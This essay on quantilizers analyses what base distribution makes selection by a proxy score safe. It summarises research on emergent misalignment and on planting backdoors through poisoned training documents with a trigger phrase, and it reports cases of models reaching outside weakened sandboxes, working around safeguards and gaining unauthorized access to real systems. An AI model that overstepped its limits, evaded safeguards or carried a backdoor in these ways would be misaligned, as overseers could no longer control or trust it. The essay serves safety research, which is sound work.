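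Developers often add such text on purpose. *Mid-Training of Large Language Models*, a 2025 survey, describes how they now train base models in stages. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models first on 30 trillion tokens in 119 languages and dialects, then on 5 trillion more with a larger share of science, code, reasoning and synthetic data (text produced by other models). For the second stage of Phi-4's training, Microsoft used synthetic text and a smaller amount of heavily filtered web pages.

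The later stages often also include examples of instructions and answers, according to VentureBeat. Arcee AI has released two versions of its 400-billion-parameter Trinity Large model that show the difference. Base was trained on the full 17 trillion tokens. TrueBase is a copy saved at 10 trillion tokens, before any instruction data, and the company says many people would consider it the true base model. In its model card, Arcee AI recommends TrueBase for research and further training, and says it has no built-in alignment.

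Some researchers would remove ordinary documents from pretraining. *FineInstructions* (2026) converted two collections of documents, of about 23 billion and 300 billion tokens, into synthetic instructions and answers, and trained 1.8-billion-parameter models on those from scratch. Such a model is never trained simply to predict what people write.

None of this makes a model unsafe. A base trained on many examples of a careful assistant may well propose fewer crimes than one trained only on the web. But the argument for trusting it then rests on the behaviour of the AI systems that wrote the examples, not on the record of human behaviour. Designers who insist on mostly human text can use an older model, which will produce weaker plans, or an early checkpoint such as TrueBase, though leaving out instruction data doesn't guarantee that people wrote the rest.

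### Emergent misalignment

If a base model contains dangerous authors, experiments should show some evidence of them. The best-known case is *emergent misalignment*, in which further training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when they trained GPT-4o to write insecure code and it began giving malicious answers to unrelated questions.

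Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, extended this to bad advice. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. They trained GPT-4o on one set at a time and tested it on 44 unrelated prompts. Correct answers did not make the model broadly misaligned, but every set of wrong answers did, and the subtly wrong ones had a slightly stronger effect than the obviously wrong ones. When asked for ten quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice began its list with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

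The same bad behaviour appeared in a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, so it can't simply result from safety training wearing off. It also appeared under reinforcement learning, where the model received a score for each answer but no examples to copy. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the training draws on something already in the model.

To find out what, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a network's internal activity into many separate features. One feature controlled misalignment most strongly. In pretraining text, it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so they called it the "toxic persona". Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the misaligned models suppressed them.

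Their explanation closely resembles the idea of a mixture of authors. In pretraining, a model learns to imitate many kinds of characters, some of them malicious. A malicious character is more likely than a helpful one to give bad car advice, so training on such advice raises the weight of the malicious character, who also recommends robbing banks. Selecting plans by score could also raise that weight when high-scoring plans are typical of a malicious character.

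Smaller models from other companies behave similarly. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, trained four open-weight models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security answers. After this training, 17% to 35% of the models' answers to general questions were misaligned, compared with at most 0.4% after training on good answers. Strengthening a single feature in one model, without any harmful training, raised the rate to 62%. The researchers also searched a million web documents for those that activated such features most. They found fan-site pages about villains, stories of domination and abuse, and sarcastic opinion pieces. The models' training data is not public, so these documents only indicate the kind of text that may have formed the features.

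Studies disagree on whether human writing alone can trigger the effect. Vetter and colleagues trained models on the documents they had found, after cleaning them up and pairing them with suitable prompts. At most 4.6% of the answers were misaligned, and in that case 32% were incoherent. When they trained models on new questions and answers that a language model had written on the same themes, the misalignment rate reached about 10%, with few incoherent answers. But Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, got broad misalignment from human writing. They trained models on chemistry questions from a public question-and-answer site, once with the highest-voted answers and once with the lowest-voted. Both made the models worse, the lowest-voted more so. Unlike the web pages that Vetter and colleagues used, those answers were already replies to questions,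 so the format may matter more than whether a machine wrote the text.

Zhang and colleagues also compared narrowly trained models with the pretrained models behind them, question by question. On 1,414 everyday questions, the harmlessness scores had an average correlation of 0.30, which explains about 9% of the variation. Knowing where a pretrained model is weak therefore does little to predict where problems will appear after further training.

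These experiments are evidence that pretrained models contain malicious authors and that fine-tuning on a few thousand examples can bring them out. They don't measure how often a quantilizer would sample such an author from a base that hasn't been fine-tuned. Wang and colleagues restored a misaligned GPT-4o almost completely with about 120 examples of secure code, which suggests that the weights of the different characters are easy to shift in either direction.

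The experiments bear more directly on a shortcut that a commenter on *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggested. Drawing hundreds of samples for every decision takes a lot of compute, so designers could train a second model on the plans that pass the filter and sample from that. The cost bound on the filtered plans would not carry over to the second model, which might generalize from them. Wang and colleagues found mild misalignment when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad, and the toxic persona feature became more active at only 5%. A flawed score could let through that much subtly bad work. Nobody appears to have tested this on a quantilizer's output.

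An agent that builds a plan step by step keeps its earlier choices in its prompt, where they can affect later choices even without further training. Vetter and colleagues cite work by Nikita Afonin and others in which examples of bad behavior in a narrow domain, placed in a prompt, were enough to make models broadly misaligned. A step-by-step quantilizer with a flawed score could add such examples to its own prompt.

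### What pretraining text about AI does

If a prompt leads a model to write as an AI, the model's behaviour may depend on what its training text says about AI. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) tested this by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. The paper uses the term *alignment prior* for the distribution of good and bad behaviour that a base model draws from when it writes as a particular character. This is close to what a quantilizer's designer needs to know about γ.

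The models' training data differed only in its text about AI. One model was trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same text with most discussion of AI filtered out. For two more, the researchers added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices and behaved either badly or well. They told each model that it was an AI and gave it 4,174 scenarios with two options each. In one scenario, the model had to design its successor to be loyal either to the developers' goals or to its own. The synthetic documents covered 2,671 of the scenarios, and the rest tested whether the effect carried over. The table gives the rate at which each base model chose the misaligned option.

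| Text about AI in training | Scenarios covered by the documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The benefit of good examples is large and carries over to new scenarios. The harm from bad examples is less certain, since it disappears in scenarios the documents didn't cover. A model that guessed at random would score 50%, so some of the 45% may reflect a small model's confusion more than a tendency to misbehave.

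Part of the difference remained after the models were trained as assistants. With a prompt asking for helpful, harmless and honest behaviour, the model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned option 34% of the time, and the one trained on good examples chose it 9% of the time. Surprisingly, the model that had read about badly behaved AI chose it less often than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away. They also found that the good examples did not protect against emergent misalignment.

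These percentages come from models choosing between two prepared answers, so they don't give the probability that a quantilizer would choose a dangerous plan. A quantilizer samples from everything the model might write, and a model that picks the better of two options could still write a terrible plan of its own. But the results do show that the base can vary with small changes in training data. Two models of equal size, with 99% of their training text in common, can differ fivefold in how they behave as an AI, and an outsider who downloads one usually doesn't know what was in the other 1%.

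### Poisoned documents

An attacker may also have planted text in the training data, since web pages are easy to edit. Such text can create a *backdoor*, which makes a model behave normally until a particular phrase, the trigger, appears in its prompt. If the attacker needed to control a fixed share of the data, larger training sets would be safer.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found instead that an attacker needs nearly the same number of poisoned documents whatever the model's size. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data. Each document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random tokens, to teach the models to produce gibberish after the trigger. A hundred documents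 didn't work, but 250 worked at every size, although the largest models had seen over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens, or about one in 600,000.

The average share of bad text is therefore a poor measure of how dangerous a base is. After the trigger, the base usually produces the poisoned behaviour, so the cost bound offers no protection even at q = 1, where the quantilizer amplifies nothing. This resembles the imitator that copies its demonstrator until an unprecedented event, except that an attacker chooses the event and can cause it, for instance by placing the trigger phrase on a web page that the agent will read.

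The pretraining experiments by Souly and colleagues tested only simple behaviours, such as producing gibberish. They also taught a partly trained model to switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened that backdoor. A quantilizer would probably reject gibberish because it scores badly, so a backdoor that produces high-scoring plans is more worrying. In experiments on later training, the researchers taught Llama 3.1 and GPT-3.5 to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present, and again the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data. Such a model passes ordinary safety tests because they don't contain the trigger. A score that rewards completing the task would also favour the model's harmful answers over any remaining refusals.

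## Existing policies and default behaviour as the base

A designer who can't vouch for the authors a language model imitates could instead use a system that is already running as the base, or one too simple to do much harm. The options range from doing nothing to an AI assistant in daily use. There are strong arguments that the simplest options are safe, but these options offer almost nothing useful to select from, and the most useful ones have misbehaved in the past.

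### Doing nothing

Marklund and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that maintains an energy grid's software. If the agent does nothing, the grid's operators keep what they had under human management. The evidence that this default is safe is the grid's record without the agent, which may cover decades.

A quantilizer can't select anything useful from a base distribution that only idles, so suppose the base idles 99% of the time and copies a human engineer the other 1%. If idling is harmless, this base is a hundred times less likely than the engineer to do something dangerous. But if idling also gets the lowest score, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 discards all of it and behaves exactly like the engineer. To select from the engineer's best tenth, it needs q = 0.001. In general, if only a share ε of the base is active, the danger probability p is multiplied by ε, but the designers must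 also multiply q by ε to get the same work done, so the ratio p/q doesn't change.

Refusals have the same effect as idling. Suppose an assistant refuses a harmful request 99 times in 100 and complies once. If the score counts completed requests, a 0.01-quantilizer always complies. A low rate of harm in the base distribution is therefore weak evidence of the quantilizer's safety if most of the other draws are refusals or idling.

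### Random actions and random programs

In the energy grid example, Marklund and colleagues expect random actions to cause minor disruptions at most, because the agent would need skill even to write a code change that reviewers would accept. This argument depends on the environment filtering out nonsensical actions, so it wouldn't hold for random presses on a control panel where one button opens a valve.

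Random actions are also almost never useful. A keyboard can produce 95 printable characters, so random typing yields a given 100-character program with probability of about 10^-198. If only that program does the job, q must be about that small to find it reliably, and the bound on harm then allows harm to grow by a factor of 10^198. A command that deletes all of a user's files can be just eight characters long, so its probability is much higher, at about 10^-16. Random typing is safe only if nobody selects from it, because selection adds the competence that the base lacks.

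### Quantilizing as a limit on output

One argument against quantilizers is that they are no better than an optimizer with a short output. According to this argument, if every strategy is written as a string of bits, a perfect optimizer restricted to n bits does about as well at any goal as a quantilizer with q = 2^-n over all strategies. On this view, q = 0.001 corresponds to about 10 bits and q = 10^-6 to about 20.

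There are fewer than 2^(n+1) strings of up to n bits, so if the base spreads its probability evenly over them, the best one has a probability above 2^-(n+1). A quantilizer with q = 2^-(n+1) must then pick that string or another that scores the same, so it does at least as well as the optimizer. If the base also includes longer strings but favours short ones, the best short string's probability is lower by a constant factor, and q has to be a few bits smaller.

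For the converse, suppose a pseudorandom generator lists strategies in a fixed order. About one in 2^n of them is in the top 2^-n fraction, so one will almost certainly appear within the first few multiples of 2^n entries. The optimizer only has to output a fixed message identifying the generator and that strategy's position on the list, which takes about n bits. It then does about as well as a typical draw from the quantilizer.

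MIRI's researchers had already considered controlling an AI by restricting its input and output, and were generally not satisfied with the idea. According to the argument, quantilizers fail for the same reason.

The equivalence holds only up to a constant number of bits, and the constant may be large. The fixed message might have to contain instructions for walking to a computer, typing in a program and attaching the equipment to carry it out. If that takes 100 bits, a quantilizer with q = 0.001 does no better than an optimizer with 110 bits of output. This isn't reassuring, but it doesn't prove that the quantilizer would fail.

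The argument's strength also depends on the base being indifferent, spreading its probability over strategies without regard to what they do. Suppose a disastrous strategy has the top score and a 20-bit description. An even spread over strings of up to 20 bits gives it a probability of about 2^-21, so a quantilizer with q set to one in two million always picks it. A base learned from a careful person might give the same strategy a probability of 2^-100, and the same quantilizer would pick it with probability 2^-79 at most.

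The converse still works for a human base if the generator lists things the person might do, but the optimizer's bits then only choose an entry from that list. A short message from a superintelligence is worrying because it could mean anything, whereas here the base has fixed what each message can mean. The argument is therefore a good one against quantilizing over random programs, but against a base of trusted behaviour it amounts to the familiar point that a smaller q means choosing from more candidates.

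### Random choice among high-reward states

An indifferent base can still protect an agent if bad options are rare. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies an agent that moves between states, each of which has a true reward between 0 and 1. The agent sees only an observed reward, which differs from the true one in corrupt states. For example, standing in the shower might short-circuit a house robot's reward sensor and produce the maximum reading. The paper measures an agent by its *regret*, the true reward it loses compared with an agent that knew everything from the start.

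Everitt and colleagues prove that if any state can be corrupt in any way, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half the highest possible. This is because for every world there is another in which each true reward r becomes 1 − r and the corruption produces the same observations. The robot therefore can't tell whether the reading from the shower or the one from baking cakes is false.

Their positive result assumes that only a small share of states are corrupt, and that the environment is easy in three ways:

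- The agent can get from any state to any other, so it is never trapped.
- It can stay in any state it likes.
- Good states are plentiful. For any level δ, at most a share δ of the states have a true reward below δ, so at least half have a true reward of 0.5 or more.

Even under these assumptions, an agent can miss nearly all the true reward available to it, whether it maximizes observed reward or treats observed reward only as evidence about true reward. Either agent comes to prefer one state, but its observations are also consistent with a world in which that state is corrupt.

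The quantilizing agent wanders until it has visited every state. It then picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, and stays there. Suppose 0.1% of the states are corrupt. The best choice of δ is then 1 − √0.001, or about 0.968. At least 3.2% of all states reach that level, and at most 0.1% are corrupt, so the agent has at most a 3.2% chance of picking a corrupt state. Otherwise it gets a reward of at least 0.968 per step. Its average reward is therefore at least 0.968 × 0.968, or about 0.94, so its regret is at most about 0.06 per step.

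This is the cost bound again, with an even spread over states as the base, p = 0.001 and q of about 0.032. Selection makes corrupt states up to 1/q, or about 32, times as likely. The protection fades as corruption spreads:

| Share of states that are corrupt | Upper limit on regret per step |
|---|---|
| 0.001% | 0.006 |
| 0.1% | 0.06 |
| 1% | 0.19 |
| 10% | 0.53 |

The result is more about wasted effort than disaster. A corrupt state can't be worth less than 0, and since the agent is never trapped, it can safely try every state once before choosing. In the real world, an agent that tried everything once would do some things it couldn't undo.

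The result also depends on whether the agent chooses at random among actions, states or policies. In one of Everitt and colleagues' examples, a single action leads to a good state and all the others lead to a corrupt one. With 1,000 actions, an agent that picks actions at random reaches the corrupt state 99.9% of the time, while one that picks at random between the two states reaches it half the time. Choosing at random among policies can fail in the same way, because thousands of them may get their reward from the same corrupt state. Everitt and colleagues therefore give a version in which the candidate policies must get their rewards from different states. They describe it as purely theoretical, because it needs too much data, memory and computation to build.

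Whether bad options are rare under a uniform distribution depends on how we count options. Using trusted behaviour as the base avoids this problem, because how often someone takes an action doesn't depend on how an observer lists the alternatives.

### Hand-written controllers

A hand-written controller, such as the program that runs a lift, has better evidence behind it than any of these. Engineers can read its code and count its operating hours. If it has made 10 million trips without an accident, they can be 95% confident that its accident rate is below about 3 per 10 million trips in buildings like those it has served.

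But such a program leaves out everything its programmers didn't think of, and it usually has only one response to each situation, so a quantilizer has nothing to select from. Designers could add random variations for the quantilizer to choose from, but the operating record wouldn't cover them.

Research on *safe policy improvement* offers a better way to use a controller like this. In *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016) consider an organization, such as a hospital, that wants to improve on its current policy, the baseline. They call a new policy safe if its expected return is at least as high as the baseline's.

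Their method starts with a model, built from past data, of how actions change the situation, and a limit on how wrong the model can be about each action in each situation. It chooses the policy with the largest worst-case improvement over the baseline across every version of the world within those limits. Keeping the baseline always gives an improvement of zero, so the chosen policy's worst-case improvement can't be negative. The new policy departs from the baseline where the model is accurate and follows it elsewhere.

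The best policy may have to choose between actions at random. Suppose the data fit two possible worlds. One action gains 1 over the baseline in the first world and nothing in the second, and another action does the reverse. Neither guarantees an improvement, but tossing a coin between them gains 0.5 on average in both worlds. Petrik and colleagues prove that finding the best policy is computationally intractable in general (NP-hard). Their practical algorithm treats the effects of the baseline's own actions as exactly known, because the data usually come from running the baseline.

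The method therefore needs a baseline that performs acceptably and that the organization can fall back on, reliable limits on the model's errors and, in Petrik and colleagues' analysis, a known true reward. Quantilizers were designed to work without knowing the true reward. Safe policy improvement allows no loss but, unlike the cost bound, it covers only the measured return. If engineers improved the lift controller's waiting times and left brake wear out of the return, the guarantee wouldn't cover that wear.

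### Deployed assistants

An AI assistant in wide use can propose competent plans for most office and programming work, so a quantilizer using it as a base would have many to choose from. This base mainly leaves out what the developers trained the model to refuse and what it cannot do. The evidence for its safety comes from tests before release and monitoring afterwards.

Some of that evidence is about a whole system, not the model alone. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. They are the same underlying model, but Fable has stricter safeguards (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). When these safeguards block a request about cybersecurity or biology, an older model answers instead (Pogorelec, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026). Fable's safety record therefore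 covers several models and a set of filters, so a quantilizer that drew its actions from the underlying model alone couldn't rely on it.

Anthropic also tested its models in a sandbox (a closed-off computing environment) that it had deliberately weakened. Pogorelec reports that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5, which came out in June. Anthropic reported in September that, in actual use, Mythos 5.1 worked around safeguards or permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions (single model responses).

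The table shows how far selection could raise these rates if every situation carried the same risk and the misbehaviour always scored well:

| Measured behaviour | Rate | Limit at q = 0.1 | Limit at q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, weakened sandbox | 39% | 100% | 100% |
| Mythos 5.2, weakened sandbox | 3.1% | 31% | 100% |
| Mythos 5.1, monitored use | under 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |

The risk may vary between scenarios. Mythos 5.2 might always reach outside the sandbox in 3.1% of them and never in the rest. Selection can't raise a probability that is already 1 or produce an action that the base never takes, so the overall rate would stay at 3.1% for any q. With q = 0.1, the true rate could be anywhere up to 31%, and narrowing that range would require repeated runs of each scenario.

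The assumption about scores is more plausible. Anthropic says the actions in monitored use were aimed at completing the user's task, not at any goal of the model's own. This makes them less sinister, but it also means that a score based on task completion would favour them.

None of these actions was a catastrophe, so their rates are not estimates of p for catastrophic harm. They do show how little is known about probabilities as low as the ones that matter. Anthropic's upper limit on the rate in monitored use, 0.01%, only just meets the danger budget for a single decision at q = 0.01. With a million decisions, the budget for each is a million times smaller.

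### Why a test rate is not a deployment rate

Anthropic weakened the sandbox on purpose, and most real tasks don't leave credentials within reach. If one real task in 1,000 offered the same opportunity, and Mythos 5.2 took it as often as in the test, it would do so in about 3 tasks in 100,000. But when the opportunity arose, a 0.1-quantilizer could still take it up to 31% of the time.

Other differences make deployment look more dangerous. Tests and monitoring count different units, and a long task may need 1,000 completions. If each completion carried an independent 0.01% risk of a workaround, about 9.5% of such tasks would contain at least one.

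Searches of past behaviour also miss incidents. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems. An AI agent had found them by scanning roughly 141,000 transcripts, too many to search by hand, of cybersecurity tests in which the model might have reached the internet. In August, Anthropic discovered a set of transcripts that the scan had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is a rate of one in 47,000, which selection at q = 0.01 could raise to one in 470.

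A model can be safer in deployment than in tests because of added safeguards. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5 as an agent without the extra safeguards it applies in production, and the model refused malicious requests least often of the models tested (*System Card*, 2026). A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, and cheema (2026) argues in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic has done little to estimate the size of this effect.

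A designer can't turn a test rate into a deployment rate without knowing how often the tested situation comes up. Comparing models on the same test is more reliable than estimating a deployment rate. The drop from 39% to 3.1% suggests that Mythos 5.2 would make a safer base than Mythos 5 for tasks in a leaky sandbox.

### Earlier checkpoints

Designers could also use an earlier training checkpoint or an older released version as the base. An older release has a longer record of use, and an earlier checkpoint has had less opportunity to learn to exploit mistakes in its training scores. Both lack the skills that later training added.

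An older model's good record is some evidence about its successors. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) cites experience with earlier models as one reason to think that severe, pervasive hidden misalignment is unlikely in the models it covers. But the report also lists as a limitation that a model's capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. Using the older model itself as the base avoids the need to infer a successor's behaviour from the older model's record, but yields weaker plans.

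An older checkpoint isn't always safer. Mythos 5 reached outside the weakened sandbox over 12 times as often as its successor, and a checkpoint saved before safety training could be worse. But greater capability can make a model's remaining bad habits more dangerous. In April 2026, Anthropic described Mythos Preview as apparently its best-aligned model to date, but its greater capability also made it better at working around restrictions. The choice between an older and a newer checkpoint therefore depends on whether the later training did more to remove bad habits or to make the remaining ones more dangerous.

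### Making each round's output the next base

Using a quantilizer that has behaved well as the trusted base for another quantilizer weakens the guarantee relative to the original base. Each round can make an action up to 1/q times as likely as it was under that round's base, so after r rounds the action can be up to (1/q)^r times as likely as it was under the first base. With q = 0.1, six rounds allow a factor of 10^6.

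If the score stays the same, repeated selection does exactly this. The top tenth of the top tenth is the top hundredth, so six rounds with q = 0.1 equal one round with q = 10^-6. Suppose a dangerous action has the top score and a probability of one in a million under the first base, and the designers test each new policy with 1,000 draws:

| Round | Probability of the dangerous action | Chance that 1,000 test draws include it |
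|---|---|---|
| First base | 10^-6 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 10^-5 | 1% |
| 2 | 10^-4 | 10% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 63% |
| 4 | 1% | Nearly 100% |
| 5 | 10% | Nearly 100% |
| 6 | 100% | 100% |

In this example, the tests would almost certainly reveal the problem by the fourth round, two rounds before the agent always takes the action. Larger steps give less warning. With q = 0.001, the probability of the action goes from one in a million to one in 1,000, and then to 100%. If the danger arises only in situations the tests don't include, the designers get no warning at any step size.

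The cap of 1/q per round also assumes that the next base is an exact copy of the last quantilizer, not a new model trained on the actions that quantilizer selected.

Comparing each new system only with the one before it can hide a large total change. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) raises a similar worry about how Anthropic assesses biological risk. Each model improves modestly on the last, and Mowshowitz isn't convinced that the method will give advance warning of the model that makes a real difference.

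Designers can avoid the build-up by keeping the first base as the reference and setting one limit for all the rounds together. With a total limit of a factor of 100 over six rounds, each round can multiply probabilities by at most 100^(1/6), or about 2.15. This requires q to be at least about 0.46, so each round can discard only about the worst half of the previous round's distribution.

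## Heavy-tailed errors in the proxy score

Choosing a safe base deals with the base's tail of rare harmful actions, but not with the proxy score's tail of actions rated far too highly. Both tails matter for a quantilizer, and they need not overlap. A page of gibberish might get an enormous score but harm nobody, while a plan that leaks customers' data might score too low for the agent ever to pick it.

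The bound on expected harm holds for any score, but it doesn't guarantee that selecting by score achieves anything. Whether selection helps depends on the score's error, U − V, and on how often very large errors occur among actions drawn from γ.

An error has a heavy tail if its chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows, and a light tail otherwise. A normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1 has a light tail and exceeds 10 about once in 10^23 draws. An error that exceeds x with probability x^-2 has a heavy tail and exceeds 10 once in 100 draws.

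### Unlimited score for almost no KL divergence

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that limiting KL divergence does not protect against heavy-tailed errors. If the score has a heavy tail under the base distribution, then for any target score and any KL limit above zero, some policy reaches that score within that limit. As the limit shrinks towards zero, the policy's score can still grow without bound, while its true value ends up no higher than the base's if true value has a light tail.

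Such a policy copies the base distribution, except that it produces scores above a very high threshold t with probability k/t, for some constant k. Because these scores exceed t, they add at least about k to the average. The policy's KL divergence from the base is roughly k/t times the logarithm of the density ratio. Under a heavy tail, that logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence approaches zero as t rises.

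Take the error that exceeds x with probability x^-2, for x of at least 1. Under the base it exceeds 10^4 with probability 10^-8. An agent that raises this to 10^-3 and otherwise copies the base has a KL divergence of:

10^-3 × ln(10^-3/10^-8) + 0.999 × ln 0.999 ≈ 0.0105 nats

Even if every one of those errors were exactly 10^4, they would add 10 to the average score. With this tail, errors above 10^4 average 2 × 10^4, so they add about 20. Higher thresholds give more score for less divergence:

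| Threshold | Chance of exceeding it, base | Chance, agent | Density ratio | KL divergence (nats) | Score added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^4 | 10^-8 | 10^-3 | 10^5 | 0.0105 | 20 |
| 10^6 | 10^-12 | 10^-4 | 10^8 | 0.0017 | 200 |
| 10^8 | 10^-16 | 10^-5 | 10^11 | 0.0002 | 2,000 |

All three agents behave like the base at least 99.9% of the time, so they can do little better than the base at the real task.

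A quantilizer can't do this. With q = 0.01, it can raise the chance of an error above 10^4 only from 10^-8 to 10^-6, and errors that large then add at most 0.02 to its average score. If the score were entirely error, the 0.01-quantilizer would draw from errors above 10, which average 20. For any q, the average is 2/√q, so the density-ratio limit keeps it finite. But the quantilizer's average score of 20 is also entirely error, so it brings no real benefit.

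The theorem proves that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think that under an ordinary KL penalty the score and the divergence would more likely grow together, in which case true value might grow too. They worry more about training that holds the KL divergence fixed, where they expect true value to end up close to the base distribution's.

### What a stricter cut-off does to true value

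Kwa and colleagues also study an agent that discards every action scoring below a threshold and picks among the rest in proportion to their base probabilities. They suggest it as a model of a satisficer, but it is also exactly a quantilizer, with q equal to the base probability of reaching the threshold, so their Theorem 5 applies directly to quantilizers. According to the theorem, if the error is independent of true value and heavy-tailed (in a slightly stronger sense than the usual one), and true value has a sufficiently lighter tail, then the average true value of the chosen actions approaches the base distribution's average as the threshold rises.

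When huge errors are much more common than huge true values, nearly every top-scoring action has a high score because of error, and its true value is like that of a random draw from the base distribution.

For an example, suppose that half of the base's actions work (V = 1) and half don't (V = 0). To score at least t, an action that works needs an error of t − 1, and one that doesn't needs an error of t. If errors exceed x with probability x^-2, those chances are 1/(t − 1)² and 1/t², which are nearly equal when t is large. If errors exceed x with probability e^-x, the action that works is always e times as likely to reach the threshold. With normal errors its advantage keeps growing. The table gives the share of the quantilizer's choices that work:

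| q | Heavy tail (x^-2) | Exponential tail | Normal (standard deviation 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 78% | 73% | 69% |
| 0.1 | 65% | 73% | 87% |
| 0.01 | 55% | 73% | 95% |
| 0.001 | 52% | 73% | 97% |

The heavy-tailed score is the best of the three at q = 0.5, because most of its errors are small, but it is almost useless at q = 0.001. At that setting, the bound on harm is 1,000 times the base's harm, so the designers have accepted a much weaker guarantee for a gain of two percentage points.

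Kwa and colleagues prove the opposite for light-tailed errors. If the error is independent of true value, its tail falls off faster than any exponential, and true value has no upper limit, then stricter selection raises the average true value without limit. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) find the three patterns in the table when true value does have an upper limit. Best-of-n keeps improving towards the best possible value under normal errors, plateaus under exponential tails, and eventually returns to the base's average under heavy tails.

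They also calculate the best n when half the answers are correct and the errors follow Student's t distribution, whose chance of exceeding x falls roughly as x^-ν. The best n is 5 for ν = 1, 11 for ν = 3 and 22 to 24 for ν = 5, and tripling the size of the errors barely changes it. These values of n correspond to a quantilizer with q between about 0.2 and 0.04, much milder than the 0.01 or 0.001 that designers might want for a hard task.

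One remedy is to cap the score. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded score rules out catastrophic Goodhart under a KL penalty. A quantilizer uses only the order of the scores, so squashing them into a fixed range matters only if it creates ties, as a hard cap does. If every score above 3 counts as 3 in the heavy-tailed example, 18% of the base's actions tie for first place. A 0.001-quantilizer that breaks the tie at random then picks an action that works 69% of the time, compared with 52% without the cap. In effect, the cap keeps q from falling below 0.18. But a cap also removes information when true value itself has a heavy tail. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would have no reason to care about very large gains or losses if its designers capped its score.

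### When the error depends on true value

The results on stricter selection all assume that the error is independent of true value, and Kwa and colleagues say this seems to be false in practice. Their theorem about policies with tiny KL divergence doesn't need the assumption.

This assumption is hard to weaken. Even if errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of true value, stricter selection can stop raising the average true value. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true value is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Ordinary actions, with true values between −1 and 1, have normal errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all other actions have no error. An exceptional action with a score of 6 or more turns up about once in a billion draws, while an ordinary action with a large enough error to score that high turns up about once in 800. Strict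 selection therefore mostly finds ordinary actions with large errors. Kwa and colleagues give 0 as the limit of the average true value. The limit works out to 1, because the better ordinary actions need slightly smaller errors to reach a given score, but the average stops growing in either case.

Selection can also do worse than picking at random. Gui and colleagues prove that if errors are normally distributed but vary most among the worst actions, best-of-n converges on the worst actions as n grows. They simulated this with true values spread evenly around zero and six levels of correlation between score and true value, from 0.5 to 0.95. In four of the six cases, performance peaked and then began to fall before n reached 512, and in the worst case it fell below random choice. One of the failing scores still ranked pairs of actions correctly 83% of the time.

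Errors of this kind seem likely when a scorer judges plans it can't follow. It may score familiar, sound plans consistently and confused plans erratically, so that the highest scores go to confused plans. A light tail therefore doesn't guarantee that selection helps.

### Reward models measured in 2024

Kwa and colleagues tested whether real scores have heavy tails, using two open reward models (networks trained to predict which answers people prefer). One had 1.4 billion parameters, and the other, Starling 7B-alpha, had 7 billion. On 30,000 sequences of random tokens, it was unclear whether Starling's scores had a heavy tail. On 16,000 sequences written by the language model Llama 7B-chat, its scores looked roughly normally distributed. The tail therefore depends on both the scorer and the base distribution, so a designer who changes γ has to measure it again.

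In a search for sequences with the highest possible Starling score, the best sequence found scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for the language model's own text. The language model has only about an e^-1340 probability of writing that sequence. An agent that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats, and its average score would rise by about 0.02. In the x^-2 example, a KL divergence of 0.01 nats was enough to raise the average by 20.

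Both reward models are small and now old. Light-tailed scores suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed, and 16,000 samples are too few to reveal errors that occur once in a million draws. Leo Gao and colleagues had earlier found that selecting strongly for high reward-model scores reduces true quality. Since the tails look light, Kwa and colleagues think this happens because errors depend on true value.

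### Rényi limits

Between a limit on KL divergence and a limit on the density ratio lies a whole family of others. The Rényi divergence of order α, for α above 1, is:

D_α = ln(Σ γ(a) × (Q(a)/γ(a))^α) / (α − 1)

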